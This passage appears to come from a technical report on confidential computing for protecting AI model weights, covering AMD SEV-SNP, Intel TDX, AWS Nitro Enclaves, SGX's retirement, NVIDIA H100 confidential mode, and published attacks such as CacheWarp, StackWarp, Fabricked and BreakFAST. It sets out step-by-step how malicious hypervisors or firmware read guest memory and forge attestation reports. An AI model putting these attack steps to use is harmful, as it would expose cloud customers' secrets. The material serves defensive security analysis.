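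After a later attack on third-generation Xeon processors, Secret Network changed the seed again and stopped accepting new nodes. It admitted only those on a list of operators it already knew and trusted, although SGX was meant to make that kind of trust unnecessary.

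## From enclaves to confidential virtual machines, 2016 to 2026

To use SGX, a developer has to divide a program into a protected and an unprotected part, and on early SGX machines all enclaves shared about 93 MB of memory. Most cloud customers rent virtual machines and run ordinary operating systems and applications on them. AMD, and later Intel, therefore extended protection to the whole virtual machine. A confidential VM can hold hundreds of gigabytes, enough for the weights of a large model, and runs existing applications unchanged. But the key owner has to trust the entire operating system inside the VM, and the processor no longer guarantees that nobody has replaced the contents of memory with an older copy.

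### SEV: one key for each virtual machine

AMD published its first white paper on memory encryption in April 2016, according to WikiChip. In slides from that August, AMD (2016) pointed out that only the hypervisor kept cloud customers apart, and that this separation sometimes failed. It cited VENOM, a 2015 bug in the QEMU virtualisation software, as an example.

AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) gives each virtual machine its own encryption key. *AMD Memory Encryption* (Kaplan, Powell and Woller, 2021) describes two layers of protection. Inside the chip, the processor tags all code and data with the number of the virtual machine they belong to and blocks all other access. When data leaves the chip for memory, an AES engine encrypts it with that virtual machine's key, so a hypervisor that reads the memory gets only ciphertext.

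The AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, generates and stores the keys. It also measures the virtual machine's initial memory. The company from the earlier example could check this measurement before sending the key that decrypts the disk holding its weights.

The virtual machine's operating system, called the guest, marks each data page as private or shared with the hypervisor. Some pages must be shared because the hypervisor still handles the guest's network and disk traffic. Code and page tables must always be private. Applications need no changes, but the guest kernel and the hypervisor do. Like SGX, SEV does not stop the provider from refusing to run the machine.

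### SEV-ES: hiding the registers

The first version of SEV protected memory but not the processor's registers. Whenever a virtual machine stopped, for example because of an interrupt, the processor saved the machine's registers where the hypervisor could read them. Kaplan (2017), in *Protecting VM Register State with SEV-ES*, gives the example of a virtual machine encrypting data with AES. The key is in a register, so a hypervisor that interrupts the machine at the right moment can copy it. The hypervisor could also change the register that holds the address of the next instruction to skip a security check.

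SEV-ES (Encrypted State) makes the processor save all the registers in one step and encrypt them with the virtual machine's key. The processor also computes a check value and stores it where no software can reach it. If the hypervisor alters the saved registers or restores an older set, the check fails and the processor does not resume the virtual machine.

However, a hypervisor sometimes needs to see registers to do its job. Suppose the guest runs CPUID, an instruction that reports the processor's features and that hypervisors usually answer themselves:

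1. The processor does not switch to the hypervisor. It raises an exception inside the guest.
2. The guest's exception handler copies the one register that contains the request to a shared page, then calls the hypervisor.
3. The processor encrypts and saves all the registers, and the hypervisor reads the request and writes its answer to the shared page.
4. The handler inspects the answer and copies it into the registers if it is acceptable.

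The hypervisor gets only the information that the guest explicitly shares. The guest also has to check whether each response from the hypervisor is plausible, which operating systems did not have to do when they could trust the hypervisor.

### SEV-SNP: an owner for every page

Even with SEV-ES, the hypervisor could write to a virtual machine's encrypted memory and controlled the tables that map the guest's addresses to physical memory. It could not read the data, but it could restore an old copy of an encrypted page or swap two pages in the tables. SGX had prevented both with its table of page owners.

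SEV-SNP (Secure Nested Paging), which AMD described in 2020 and released with its third-generation EPYC processors in 2021, extends this idea to ordinary server memory. The Reverse Map Table has an entry for each 4 KB page that records whether the page belongs to the hypervisor or to a particular virtual machine, and at which guest address it should appear. Assigning a page takes an action from each side:

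1. The hypervisor uses a special instruction to assign the page to a virtual machine at a given guest address. The processor marks the entry as not yet validated.
2. The guest validates the page with another instruction, and keeps its own record that it has done so.
3. Each time the guest uses the page, the processor compares the owner and guest address with the table. It raises a fault if they do not match or if the page is not validated.
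4. If the hypervisor tries to write to the page, the processor blocks it.

If the hypervisor later assigns a different page to the same guest address, the new page starts as not validated, and the guest's next access causes an exception. The guest's record shows that it has already validated that address, so it can detect the substitution and stop. The protection fails if the guest validates the address again instead.

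Each entry takes 16 bytes, so the table needs about 4 GB for a terabyte of memory. SEV-SNP also lets the guest request a signed attestation report at any time and include 64 bytes of its own data in the report. This is enough space for the hash of a nonce and public key used in an SGX key release.

| Version | What the hypervisor could do before | What closed the gap |
|---|---|---|
| SEV | Read the virtual machine's memory | A separate encryption key for each virtual machine |
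| SEV-ES | Read and change its registers | Encrypted registers with a check value |
| SEV-SNP | Overwrite, restore or exchange its encrypted pages | A table of page owners |

The original SEV-SNP stopped the hypervisor from writing to the virtual machine's pages but still let it read the ciphertext. Attackers used this access to recover keys, and AMD (2022) then issued guidance for software developers on its effects.

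### TDX: Intel's module between hypervisor and guest

Intel introduced Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) with its fourth-generation Xeon processors in January 2023. Intel uses the term "trust domain" for a virtual machine that TDX protects.

AMD left the mapping tables with the hypervisor and had the processor check them. Intel moved the tables from the hypervisor to the TDX module, software that Intel writes and signs. The processor loads the module only if the signature is valid, and runs it in a special mode from memory that the hypervisor cannot access.

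The hypervisor still decides when a trust domain runs and how much memory it gets, but it has to call the module to carry out these decisions. When the trust domain stops, the module saves its registers and clears them before returning to the hypervisor. To add memory:

1. The hypervisor chooses a free page and calls the module to map it at a given guest address.
2. The module looks up the page in its own table of owners, and refuses if the page is already in use.
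3. The module writes the mapping into the trust domain's secure page tables.
4. The guest accepts the page, and the module fills it with zeros before the guest can use it.

The hypervisor keeps ordinary page tables for memory that the guest shares with it. The secure page tables are too large to keep on the chip, so they are stored in main memory, encrypted with the trust domain's key. Intel's module can therefore enforce its rules only if nobody changes those tables in the memory chips.

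A key owner also has to trust the module, and any bug in it could affect every trust domain on the machine. Intel can fix the module without designing a new processor, and a quote includes the module's version, so the key owner can refuse old versions. The counterpart in AMD's design is the Secure Processor's firmware.

### Nitro Enclaves: Amazon as the guarantor

Amazon Web Services (AWS) released Nitro Enclaves in 2020. Despite the name, a Nitro enclave is a small virtual machine. A customer who rents a virtual machine sets aside some of its processor cores and memory, and AWS's hypervisor starts the enclave on them. The enclave has no disk, no network connection and no way for an administrator to log in. It can exchange data only with the customer's original virtual machine, through a local channel.

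AWS's Nitro system isolates an enclave from the virtual machine that launched it, using AWS's own hardware cards, a security chip and a deliberately small hypervisor. Nitro also signs the attestation document, which contains hashes of the enclave's software. The signature's certificate chain leads to an AWS root certificate, not to one from Intel or AMD. AWS's key management service (KMS) can check the document and release a key only to an enclave with the expected hashes.

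This arrangement suits a company that fears its own administrators or an intruder in its main virtual machine. An attacker who takes over that machine through a bug in the web server still cannot read a key in the enclave. AWS says that its own operators have no means of access either, and its hypervisor has no login for them. But AWS designs the hypervisor, installs it and signs the statement that it is in place, so for a company that wants protection from AWS itself, a valid document is only AWS's own assurance.

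Nitro Enclaves do not depend on Intel's or AMD's TEE features, so flaws in SGX or SEV-SNP do not automatically affect them. AWS can also offer them on processors of its own design.

### Encryption without the counters

According to Gueron, the counter tree of the first SGX processors, including its version numbers and tags, took up about 26 MB of main memory for 96 MB of data.

If Intel had kept the design for 512 GB of data, the version numbers and tags would have taken 128 GB and the higher levels of the tree another 9 GB. The tree would have needed seven levels between the versions and the root instead of three, so reading one block could have meant fetching ten instead of six. Caching would have avoided most of the extra fetches for a program that reads its data in order, as a language model reads its weights. But the versions and tags alone would still have added a quarter to the traffic,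 and memory speed often limits how fast a model can answer.

When Intel brought SGX to its mainstream server processors in 2021, it dropped the counter tree and raised the enclave memory limit to as much as 512 GB per processor. That is enough to fit the 140 GB model, which was about 1,400 times too large for the first enclaves. TDX also has no counter tree, and AMD's SEV never had one.

Server SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP use a method called AES-XTS, or on some AMD processors a close relative that behaves in the same way here. AES-XTS encrypts 16 bytes at a time with two keys, K₁ and K₂:

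T = AES(K₂; address)

ciphertext = AES(K₁; data ⊕ T) ⊕ T

T is called the tweak. The full standard encrypts a position once and derives the tweaks for neighbouring blocks from the result by a quick multiplication, but each tweak still depends only on the key and the position. If the host copies a block to another address, the tweak there is different and the block does not decrypt correctly. The formula contains no version number, so the same key and position give the same tweak on every write.

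With smaller numbers, the calculation for the program that allows five guesses at a password fits on paper. In this example, each block holds a number from 0 to 15, written in four bits. The rule E(x) = 5x + 3, keeping only the remainder after division by 16, replaces AES. This rule offers no security, but like AES it gives each input a different output, so it can be reversed. The tweak for the address of the count is 9.

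After one wrong guess, the count is 1. The engine computes 1 ⊕ 9 = 8, then E(8) = 43, which leaves the remainder 11, and finally 11 ⊕ 9 = 2. It stores a 2. If the user then guesses wrongly once more and enters the right password on the third try, the program resets the count:

| Event | Count | Count ⊕ tweak | After E | Stored in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| First wrong guess | 1 | 8 | 11 | 2 |
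| Second wrong guess | 2 | 11 | 10 | 3 |
| Right password | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The stored value is 9 both times the count is 0. Someone watching the memory can tell, without the key, that the count has returned to its first value. This property, called determinism, means that the same data at the same address under the same key always gives the same ciphertext. The first SGX engine would have produced an unrelated value because the version number had changed.

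The watcher can also keep a copy of the first 9 and put it back after the second wrong guess. The engine reverses the steps: 9 ⊕ 9 = 0, the input for which E gives 0 is 9, and 9 ⊕ 9 = 0. The program reads a count of 0 and allows five more guesses. If the watcher instead copies the 9 to an address whose tweak is 6, it decrypts to 10, which is meaningless there.

Host software cannot perform this replay on SEV-SNP or TDX, because the processor blocks its writes to private memory. Server SGX also still blocks outside software from reading or writing enclave pages. A device on the memory bus bypasses these checks. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built one that makes the memory discard selected writes, leaving the old ciphertext in place. They used it to change a trust domain's secure page tables.

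The provider would gain little by replaying the weights, because an old copy is the same as the current one. Replaying a stale page table is more dangerous because it can direct the processor to memory it should not access. The company therefore needs freshness even if the secret it is protecting stays the same for months.

### TDX's two integrity modes

AES-XTS encryption does not detect tampering. If someone changes a block of ciphertext, it decrypts to random-looking data, and the program may keep using it. TDX offers two ways to catch some of these changes, and the provider chooses between them when it sets up the server.

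Logical integrity, the default according to De Meulemeester and colleagues, attaches one extra bit to each 64-byte block to show whether it belongs to TDX. If the hypervisor reads such a block, it gets zeros instead of the ciphertext, so it cannot exploit the encryption's determinism as the watcher in the example does. If it writes to the block, the bit changes and the trust domain's next read fails. The bit is not secret and does not depend on the data, so it does not protect against someone who alters the contents directly in the memory chips.

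Cryptographic integrity adds a 28-bit tag, which the processor computes from the block with a secret key. A random change to the block has about a 1 in 268 million chance of passing the check. The tag also reveals when someone has replaced a block with one written under another virtual machine's key. But it contains no version number, so if an attacker puts back an old block together with its old tag, the check still passes.

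| Design | Same data written twice at one address | Someone alters the ciphertext in the memory chips | Someone restores an old block and its tag, if any |
|---|---|---|---|
| First SGX processors | Different ciphertext | Detected | Detected |
| Server SGX | Same ciphertext | Decrypts to noise | Accepted |
| TDX, logical integrity | Same ciphertext | Decrypts to noise | Accepted |
| TDX, cryptographic integrity | Same ciphertext | Detected | Accepted |
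| SEV-SNP | Same ciphertext | Decrypts to noise | Accepted |

De Meulemeester and colleagues found that cryptographic integrity would block the part of their attack that crosses from one virtual machine's key to another's. It would not stop a provider from starting its own trust domain and overwriting the measurement that appears in that domain's attestation report, because everything involved is under the same key.

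### A whole operating system to trust

AMD used the size of the Linux kernel to argue that customers should not have to trust the host. Kaplan and colleagues point out that the kernel grew from fewer than 200,000 lines of code to almost 22 million, and that a typical system loads close to 5.5 MB of kernel code, all of which must be free of bugs to avoid a compromise. A confidential VM keeps the host's kernel out of the TCB, but the TCB usually still includes the guest's own copy of Linux. Fuhry's slides for Intel, *Intel TDX Deep Dive* (2024), list the guest operating system and its administrator among the elements that could access confidential data under TDX, whereas under SGX only the enclave could.

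| | SGX enclave | SEV-SNP virtual machine | TDX trust domain | Nitro enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's software in the TCB | The enclave program and its libraries | Guest operating system and applications | Guest operating system and applications | A small operating system and one application |
| Manufacturer's part | Processor, microcode and Intel's own enclaves | Processor and Secure Processor firmware | Processor, TDX module and Intel's quoting enclave | Processor |
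| Provider's hypervisor in the TCB | No | No | No | Yes |
| Who vouches for the quote | Intel | AMD | Intel | AWS |

Because the TCB is larger, a bug in a network driver or a forgotten remote-login service can expose the weights, even if the inference program is flawless. Many of the guest's drivers were written when the hypervisor was trusted, so they may accept malformed data from it. The company can reduce these risks by removing drivers, disabling logins and building a minimal system that runs only one program, but it then has to do some of the work that confidential VMs were supposed to save.

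Attestation is also harder with confidential VMs. An SGX measurement covers the complete program at launch, but a confidential VM's launch measurement may cover only the virtual firmware that starts the guest. The firmware then has to measure the kernel, its settings and the disk. If the company checks only the launch measurement, the provider could start the approved firmware with a different kernel. Each update to one of these parts produces a new measurement for the company to approve.

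An SGX enclave remains the neater design for a 32-byte signing key, because a few thousand lines of code can do the job. Running a large model requires an inference server, GPU drivers and many libraries anyway, so leaving out the operating system would remove a smaller share of the code.

### The end of SGX

When Intel removed SGX from its consumer processors, it promised to continue it on servers, describing its plans there as "full steam ahead". When Intel launched TDX, SecurityWeek still reported that TDX was not a replacement for SGX. Intel changed course on October 9, 2026. The coming Xeon generation, Diamond Rapids, will be the last to support SGX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Intel plans to launch those processors in 2027 (Tom's Hardware, *Intel Xeon 7 ‘Diamond Rapids’ CPUs officially launching in 2027*, 2026) and will support existing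 SGX platforms into the early 2030s.

Antipov (2026), in *Конец эпохи SGX* ("The end of the SGX era"), summarises Intel's newsroom post and its reasons. Developers have to adapt their applications to SGX, which is worthwhile for a small critical component but makes thousands of virtual servers harder to build and maintain. TDX runs existing software, and Microsoft, Google, IBM and Alibaba already offer it in their clouds. Intel wants to concentrate on extending TDX to accelerators and adding post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. It also expects demand from companies whose AI agents handle internal documents. Intel did not list the attacks on SGX among its reasons.

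LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026) describes the decision as an implicit admission that AMD had made the better choice for hosting companies. That is a fair reading of the market, since AMD started with whole virtual machines and Intel has now settled on them. But they are not necessarily better for every key owner. Antipov notes that a confidential VM does not reproduce everything an enclave offers, and that organisations that use SGX to verify one particular component will have to rethink their design. Intel's transition guide points these organisations to TDX and to confidential containers, which package individual applications inside confidential VMs.

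Intel also has to replace SGX in its own TDX attestation. On current processors, the TDX module produces a report about a trust domain, and an SGX quoting enclave turns it into a signed quote. The first Xeon generation after Diamond Rapids will need another way to produce the quote, and key owners will have to update their verifiers to accept it.

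## Attacks by the hypervisor and firmware on confidential virtual machines, 2017 to 2026

A cloud provider installs the hypervisor and motherboard firmware on its servers, so it can change both without attaching anything to the hardware. AMD and Intel treat this software as hostile in their threat models for SEV-SNP and TDX, but researchers have used it to read guests' memory, undo their writes and forge their measurements.

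The earliest attacks exploited gaps in the original SEV design. In 2017, Hetzelt and Buhren took advantage of SEV leaving a guest's registers unencrypted. Morbitzer and colleagues extracted a guest's entire memory by remapping its pages (cited in Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, *FABRICKED*, 2026).

Suppose the guest runs a web server that sends out a public document. The hypervisor finds the page of memory that holds the document, then changes the mapping so that the same guest address leads to a different page, perhaps one holding a decryption key. The processor decrypts that page as usual, because it belongs to the same guest and has not moved in physical memory. The web server then sends the key to whoever requested the document. By repeating this for every page, the hypervisor can copy all of the guest's memory. SEV-SNP stops the attack because the processor checks each guest address against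 its table of page owners.

### Secrets in ciphertext that repeats

SEV-SNP originally let the hypervisor read a guest's encrypted memory, and the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same ciphertext. CipherLeaks, published in 2021, applied this to the block of memory where the processor saves a guest's registers whenever the guest stops. The block stays at one address, so the hypervisor can tell whether a register holds the same value as at an earlier stop.

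Constant-time code does not prevent this leak. The constant-time signing program from the SGX attacks uses a mask that is all ones when a digit of the key is 1 and all zeros when it is 0. If the program stores the mask at a fixed address, only two ciphertexts ever appear there. Call them A and B. For the key 1011, the hypervisor sees:

A, B, A, A

The first digit of such a key is always 1, so A stands for 1 and B for 0. The hypervisor also has to time its observations correctly, and the SEV-Step tool helps by stopping the guest after each instruction. To hide the pattern of As and Bs, the programmer has to make every write look different, for example by combining each value with a fresh random number before storing it.

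According to Schlüter and colleagues, HyperTheft (2024) used ciphertext to extract the weights of neural networks, and CipherSteal used it to extract users' inputs. Weights are hard to recover from their own ciphertext. A program writes them to memory once, so their ciphertext does not change, and each 16-byte block holds eight two-byte weights, which gives far too many combinations to guess. But the program also computes intermediate results from the weights and the input, and it may write these to the same addresses repeatedly. An attacker who works backwards from the resulting ciphertext patterns has to reconstruct the weights, whereas one who can read the guest's memory in plaintext gets an exact copy.

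Two other attacks, Relocate+Vote and Heracles, used an SEV-SNP function that moves a guest's page to a new physical address. Ciphertexts from different addresses cannot normally be compared, because the encryption uses a different tweak for each address. By moving pages, the hypervisor can have two pieces of data encrypted at the same address, one after the other, and compare the ciphertexts to see whether the data match.

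AMD later responded with ciphertext hiding on Zen 5 server processors. When the hypervisor reads a guest's private memory, it gets a fixed value instead of the ciphertext. The provider has to turn the feature on, so a key owner should check for it in the attestation report. The encryption is still deterministic, so someone who taps the memory bus can see when values repeat. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix for TEE.fail, a physical attack of this kind.

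### Changing a guest's behaviour without writing to its memory

SEV-SNP blocks the hypervisor from writing to a guest's pages, but CacheWarp (2023) and StackWarp (January 2026) changed what a guest did without writing to them.

When a program writes to memory, the processor usually changes only the copy in its cache and updates the memory chips later. CacheWarp uses INVD, a processor instruction that empties the cache without saving its contents. For example, a program in a confidential VM that allows five guesses at a password changes its count from 0 to 1 after a wrong guess. If the hypervisor interrupts the program and issues INVD before the 1 reaches the memory chips, the guest next reads the old 0. This is a replay that doesn't require the hypervisor to copy or restore any ciphertext. The same method can restore an old return address, which tells the processor where to continue after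 a routine finishes. The Hacker News reports that CacheWarp allowed attackers to break into encrypted virtual machines and gain higher privileges inside them.

StackWarp targets the stack, the area of memory where a program keeps return addresses and temporary values. A register called the stack pointer marks the current position in the stack, and AMD processors have a circuit, the stack engine, that speeds up changes to this pointer. Researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center found an undocumented control bit that affects the stack engine. If hyper-threading is on, an attacker who runs a program on the same core as the guest can use this bit to shift the guest's stack pointer. The guest then reads the wrong value or returns to the wrong address, although its memory is intact and correctly encrypted.

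The researchers recovered a 2,048-bit RSA key from a single faulty signature, using the same mathematics as Plundervolt. They also logged in through OpenSSH without the password and ran their own code in the guest's kernel. The last result is the most serious for a company protecting a model. A guest's kernel can read everything in the guest, including the weights, so an attack on integrity can also expose secrets.

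StackWarp affects AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 designs, and AMD's list of affected server products starts with the EPYC 7003 series, the first with SEV-SNP. AMD rated the flaw as medium severity and released microcode in July and October 2025. CISPA describes the patches as hot-loadable, so a provider can install them without restarting the server. The researchers also advised operators to consider turning off hyper-threading for guests with high integrity requirements. A key owner can verify this setting. Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde's *BREAKFAST* (2026) explains that the attestation report includes the guest's launch policy, which specifies whether the guest may run with hyper-threading.

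### How Fabricked left the table of page owners empty

Fabricked, which Schlüter and colleagues disclosed in April 2026, disables SEV-SNP's main protection before any guest starts. The attack requires control of the hypervisor and the motherboard firmware, but not physical access or code inside the guest.

AMD builds its server processors from several smaller chips connected by a network called Infinity Fabric. Part of this network, the Data Fabric, routes each read or write by its address. Most addresses lead to the memory chips, but some lead to devices, such as a network card, which the processor controls by reading and writing those addresses. The Data Fabric has separate routing rules for memory and for devices. Devices differ between motherboards, so the motherboard's firmware writes the device rules each time the server starts. AMD does not trust this firmware, and its Secure Processor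 is supposed to check the configuration before turning on SEV-SNP.

The attack works as follows:

1. The altered firmware omits two calls to the Secure Processor, one of which locks the routing rules. The device rules therefore stay open to changes after the operating system has started.
2. The hypervisor adds a device rule for the range of memory that will hold the Reverse Map Table, SEV-SNP's table of page owners. No device responds at those addresses.
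3. The hypervisor asks the Secure Processor to initialise SEV-SNP. The Secure Processor writes the table's starting entries, but the Data Fabric applies the device rule first and discards them.
4. The Secure Processor reports success, and the hypervisor removes the extra rule.

The memory rules were write-protected throughout. The attack succeeded because the Secure Processor connects to the Data Fabric as a device does, and the Data Fabric checks the device rules first for requests from the device side. The same redirection had no effect on the CPU's main cores.

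The table is in ordinary memory, and some of its entries protect the pages that contain it. Since the Secure Processor's entries never reach the table, whatever the hypervisor wrote there beforehand remains. The hypervisor can fill in entries that let it write to the table, then reassign any guest's pages at any time.

### Reading memory and forging the measurement

The Secure Processor keeps a page of information about each guest, including its measurement and whether debugging is on. It encrypts this page, but only the Reverse Map Table stops the hypervisor from overwriting it. Schlüter and colleagues exploited this reliance on the table in two ways.

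In this attack, the hypervisor reads a guest's memory by turning on debugging after the guest has passed attestation. The debug setting is a single bit within a 16-byte encrypted block. The hypervisor cannot choose what a new ciphertext decrypts to, but any change gives a random-looking result, so the bit has a one-in-two chance of being on. The hypervisor tries different ciphertexts until the Secure Processor decrypts the guest's memory for it. This should take two attempts on average, and in 1,006 runs it took a mean of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds. The guest cannot detect the failed attempts or the change.

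To forge an attestation report, the hypervisor first starts the program the company has approved and copies its 48-byte encrypted measurement. It then starts a different program and overwrites that program's encrypted measurement with the copy. The Secure Processor uses the same encryption key for these pages until the server restarts, so the copied bytes decrypt to the approved measurement, which the Secure Processor signs. The researchers report that this worked every time. The company would see a valid report and send the key for its weights to a program that passes it to the provider.

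Foreshadow extracted Intel's attestation key, which let attackers sign quotes on any computer. Fabricked makes a genuine AMD processor sign a false report, and the signing key never leaves the chip. The provider can therefore forge reports only on servers it has attacked, but AMD has no stolen key to revoke.

The researchers tested one Zen 5 processor, an EPYC 9135, and did not try the attack on a cloud provider's servers. Some motherboards accept only firmware signed by their manufacturer, which would stop an ordinary customer from installing altered firmware. But this protection is separate from SEV-SNP, and large cloud providers often have their own motherboards.

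AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) rates the flaw 5.9 out of 10, with a high impact on integrity and none on confidentiality. That rating is too low for a key owner, because the debug attack lets the hypervisor read the guest's decrypted memory.

### A second attack through the same network

BreakFAST, by Giersfeld and colleagues from the same group at ETH Zurich, worked on both Zen 4 and Zen 5. The processor contains internal control devices whose addresses the hypervisor can change. The hypervisor moves one of them to an address that the Secure Processor treats as ordinary memory. It then uses the debug function of a guest it started for the attack to make the Secure Processor write to that address. The write goes to the control device instead of memory. The device rejects such writes from the hypervisor but accepts this one because the Secure Processor has the highest privilege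 on the chip.

This let the researchers turn off the check that keeps devices out of guests' memory. They then used a graphics card to turn on debugging in a guest or replace its measurement, as in Fabricked. The debug attack succeeded in all 100,000 runs and took 3.2 milliseconds on average. AMD (2026) assigned BreakFAST two vulnerability numbers and rated the more serious vulnerability 8.5 because an attacker might also be able to run code on the Secure Processor.

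Both attacks depend on how the chip routes the Secure Processor's requests. If a device's address range overlaps with memory, a request to the overlap goes to the device. AMD describes the flaws as missing locks and a missing check that a lock is on, so its patches appear to stop the hypervisor from creating the overlap. It is unclear whether AMD has also changed the routing, and Schlüter and colleagues could not tell whether changing it would require a new processor. Giersfeld and colleagues regard the two attacks as examples of a wider class, in which a hypervisor attacks guests by reconfiguring the network inside the chip.

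### What reviewers found in TDX

Intel has given large cloud providers access to the source code of its TDX module. Google Project Zero (2023) and Google Cloud reviewed version 1.0 before its release and confirmed ten vulnerabilities. According to SecurityWeek, the audit took nine months, and Intel changed the code to fix nine of the ten. Microsoft and Intel later reviewed version 1.5 and found several more.

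Version 1.5 of the Intel TDX module supports live migration, which moves a running trust domain to another server so that the provider can repair or update the first one without interrupting the customer. Live migration and support for virtual machines inside trust domains added 34,862 lines to the module. Google and Intel spent five months examining the new code in 2025. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports five vulnerabilities, one of which let the host take over a trust domain completely.

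During a migration, the module on the receiving server rebuilds the trust domain, including its settings, from encrypted data. It may pause partway to let the host handle an interrupt. The reviewers found that during this pause the host could call the function that normally creates a new trust domain, with debugging turned on and another setting deliberately invalid. The function rejected the request, but it had already stored the debug setting and did not reset it. The module then resumed the migration without rechecking the settings. With debugging on, the host could read the key that protects the migrated data and use it to decrypt the trust domain's memory.

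The provider would need only one server, because it could start a migration from a machine to itself, leave it unfinished, and copy out memory while the original trust domain kept running. The company's attestation check would not reveal this, because it took place before the migration. The flaw would have given the provider all the weights as well as any key.

Intel fixed the flaw by blocking the creation function once a migration has begun. A trust domain that does not allow migration was never vulnerable, and its quote shows this setting. The company can therefore refuse to release its key to any trust domain that allows migration, but its service would then stop whenever the provider took the server out of use.

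The other four vulnerabilities exposed parts of the module's own memory, three of them through speculative execution. Google found no evidence that anyone had exploited the five vulnerabilities against its customers.

The review did not cover side channels. It also left out the Intel code that checks how the firmware has configured the server, because the source was not available. This second gap matters because of Fabricked. Schlüter and colleagues also considered attacking Intel's processors, but gave up because Intel does not document these checks. In its 2023 review, Google did consider malicious firmware and found no weakness, but complained that specifications and source code were missing. No one has published an Intel equivalent of Fabricked, but outsiders have had much less opportunity to look for one.

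Intel employees have found flaws in the processors that the module runs on. Intel (2025) lists two flaws in how Xeon 6 processors handle memory. These might let a privileged user, such as the provider's administrator, gain further access to SGX or TDX. Intel (2026) describes another Xeon 6 flaw that could leak information from systems using TDX. Microcode updates fix all three.

In April 2026, researchers from the University of California San Diego, CISPA and Google published TDXRay, which lets a malicious host infer data from a trust domain by watching caches and timing. Intel responded in its own *TDXRay* (2026) that software inside the TEE can prevent this by following Intel's guidance. It had given SGX developers a similar answer years before. TDX has countermeasures that make it harder to stop a guest after every instruction, but Swidowski and colleagues note that earlier research had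 bypassed them.

### How a key owner can check for a patch

An AMD attestation report includes version numbers for the processor's security firmware and microcode. As with SGX, the signing key depends on these versions, so outdated firmware cannot pass for a newer release. To exclude servers that are vulnerable to Fabricked, AMD tells key owners to require the following values:

| Server processors | Date AMD released the fix to manufacturers | Minimum "SNP" version in the report |
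|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 (Zen 3) | December 2, 2025 | 0x1D, with mitigation bit 4 |
| EPYC 8004 and 9004 (Zen 4) | December 15, 2025 | 0x1C |
| EPYC 9005 (Zen 5) | November 26, 2025 | 0x5 |

It is harder to confirm that a server has the BreakFAST fixes, because AMD removed their version values from its bulletin on September 24, 2026, and no longer publishes them. The fixes were in the same firmware packages as the Fabricked fix, so a server with the values above probably has both.

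Intel fixed the five TDX vulnerabilities from the Google review in module versions 1.5.24, 1.5.25 and 2.0.14, depending on the processor. The company that owns the weights can set its own minimum for the module's security version or rely on the status from Intel's patch list. If it relies on the list, it needs the early edition to exclude servers with the migration flaw, because the standard edition will not reflect these fixes until February 2027.

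Even the early edition may lag behind available fixes. When Intel disclosed the Xeon 6 flaw in August 2026, the microcode was available but the TCB recovery was only planned. Until Intel carries out the recovery, an "UpToDate" status is not evidence that the provider has installed the fix.

Customers also learn about flaws later than their providers do. Schlüter and colleagues point out that vendors have to tell cloud providers first so the providers can install patches, although in this threat model the provider may be the attacker. The researchers reported Fabricked to AMD on August 3, 2025, and AMD published its bulletin on April 14, 2026. No fixed firmware existed between August and late November. A company that required the newest firmware as soon as AMD released it could have excluded vulnerable servers from around the end of 2025, months before it learned of the flaw.

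## Extending protection to GPUs and TPUs, 2022 to 2026

A confidential VM can hold 140 GB of weights, but it does not protect the copy that a large model needs in the memory of a GPU or other accelerator. The host's administrators can normally read that memory and change the GPU's settings over PCIe, the connection between the main processor and its devices.

NVIDIA first offered partial protection on its A100 GPU. Microsoft, which worked on it with NVIDIA, describes a mode called Ampere Protected Memory that sets aside part of the GPU's memory and allows only encrypted and authenticated traffic in and out. The mode hid data but did not protect the programs running on the GPU. The H100, announced in 2022, was NVIDIA's first GPU to protect both. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a company white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), dates the feature's early release to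 July 2023 and its general release to February 2024.

### How the H100 connects to a confidential VM

The H100 needs a confidential VM on an AMD or Intel processor, and NVIDIA's driver runs inside that VM. NVIDIA has published only an outline of the design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, filled in many of the details by tracing the open-source parts of the driver and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents. The GPU starts as follows:

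1. The provider switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it, which erases its memory.
2. The GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on each piece of firmware before running it, and records hashes of the firmware and of important settings.
3. A firewall in the GPU blocks the host from the protected memory and from most of the control registers.
4. The driver and the GPU agree on a secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which works even though the host sees every message. From this secret they derive separate keys for each type of traffic, 44 in all on an H100.
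5. A verifier checks an attestation report from the GPU. Programs can use the GPU only after the report has passed.

A Diffie-Hellman exchange does not show who is at the other end, so the host could pose as a GPU. To prevent this, NVIDIA burns a unique private key into each GPU during manufacture and issues a certificate for it. The GPU derives a second key, its attestation key, from a fused secret and the measurements of its firmware, so different firmware leads to a different key. The verifier follows the signatures from NVIDIA to the report:

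NVIDIA's root certificate → two intermediate certificates → GPU's identity key → attestation key → report

The processor does not let devices read a confidential VM's private memory. The weights therefore reach the GPU through a staging buffer, a piece of memory that the VM shares with the host:

1. Software in the VM encrypts a piece of the weights and adds an authentication tag.
2. It copies the encrypted piece to the staging buffer, where the host can see only ciphertext.
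3. The GPU fetches the piece, checks the tag and decrypts the piece into its protected memory.

The VM and the GPU each count the messages and use the count in the encryption, so the GPU rejects any old message the host resends. The memory encryption in TDX and SEV-SNP lacks this protection, called freshness. Results return to the VM in the same way. The GPU's computing units cannot write outside the protected memory, and the copy engines that move data out encrypt it first.

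Confidential mode also disables the GPU's debugging port and its performance counters, which record events during a computation and could reveal something about the data. The baseboard management controller, a small computer that technicians use to manage a server remotely, gets only general information about the GPU's health. Developers who need the counters can use a separate mode that leaves them on. The attestation report shows when a GPU is in this mode, and the company should refuse to release its key to that GPU.

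### The H100 isolates its memory but does not encrypt it

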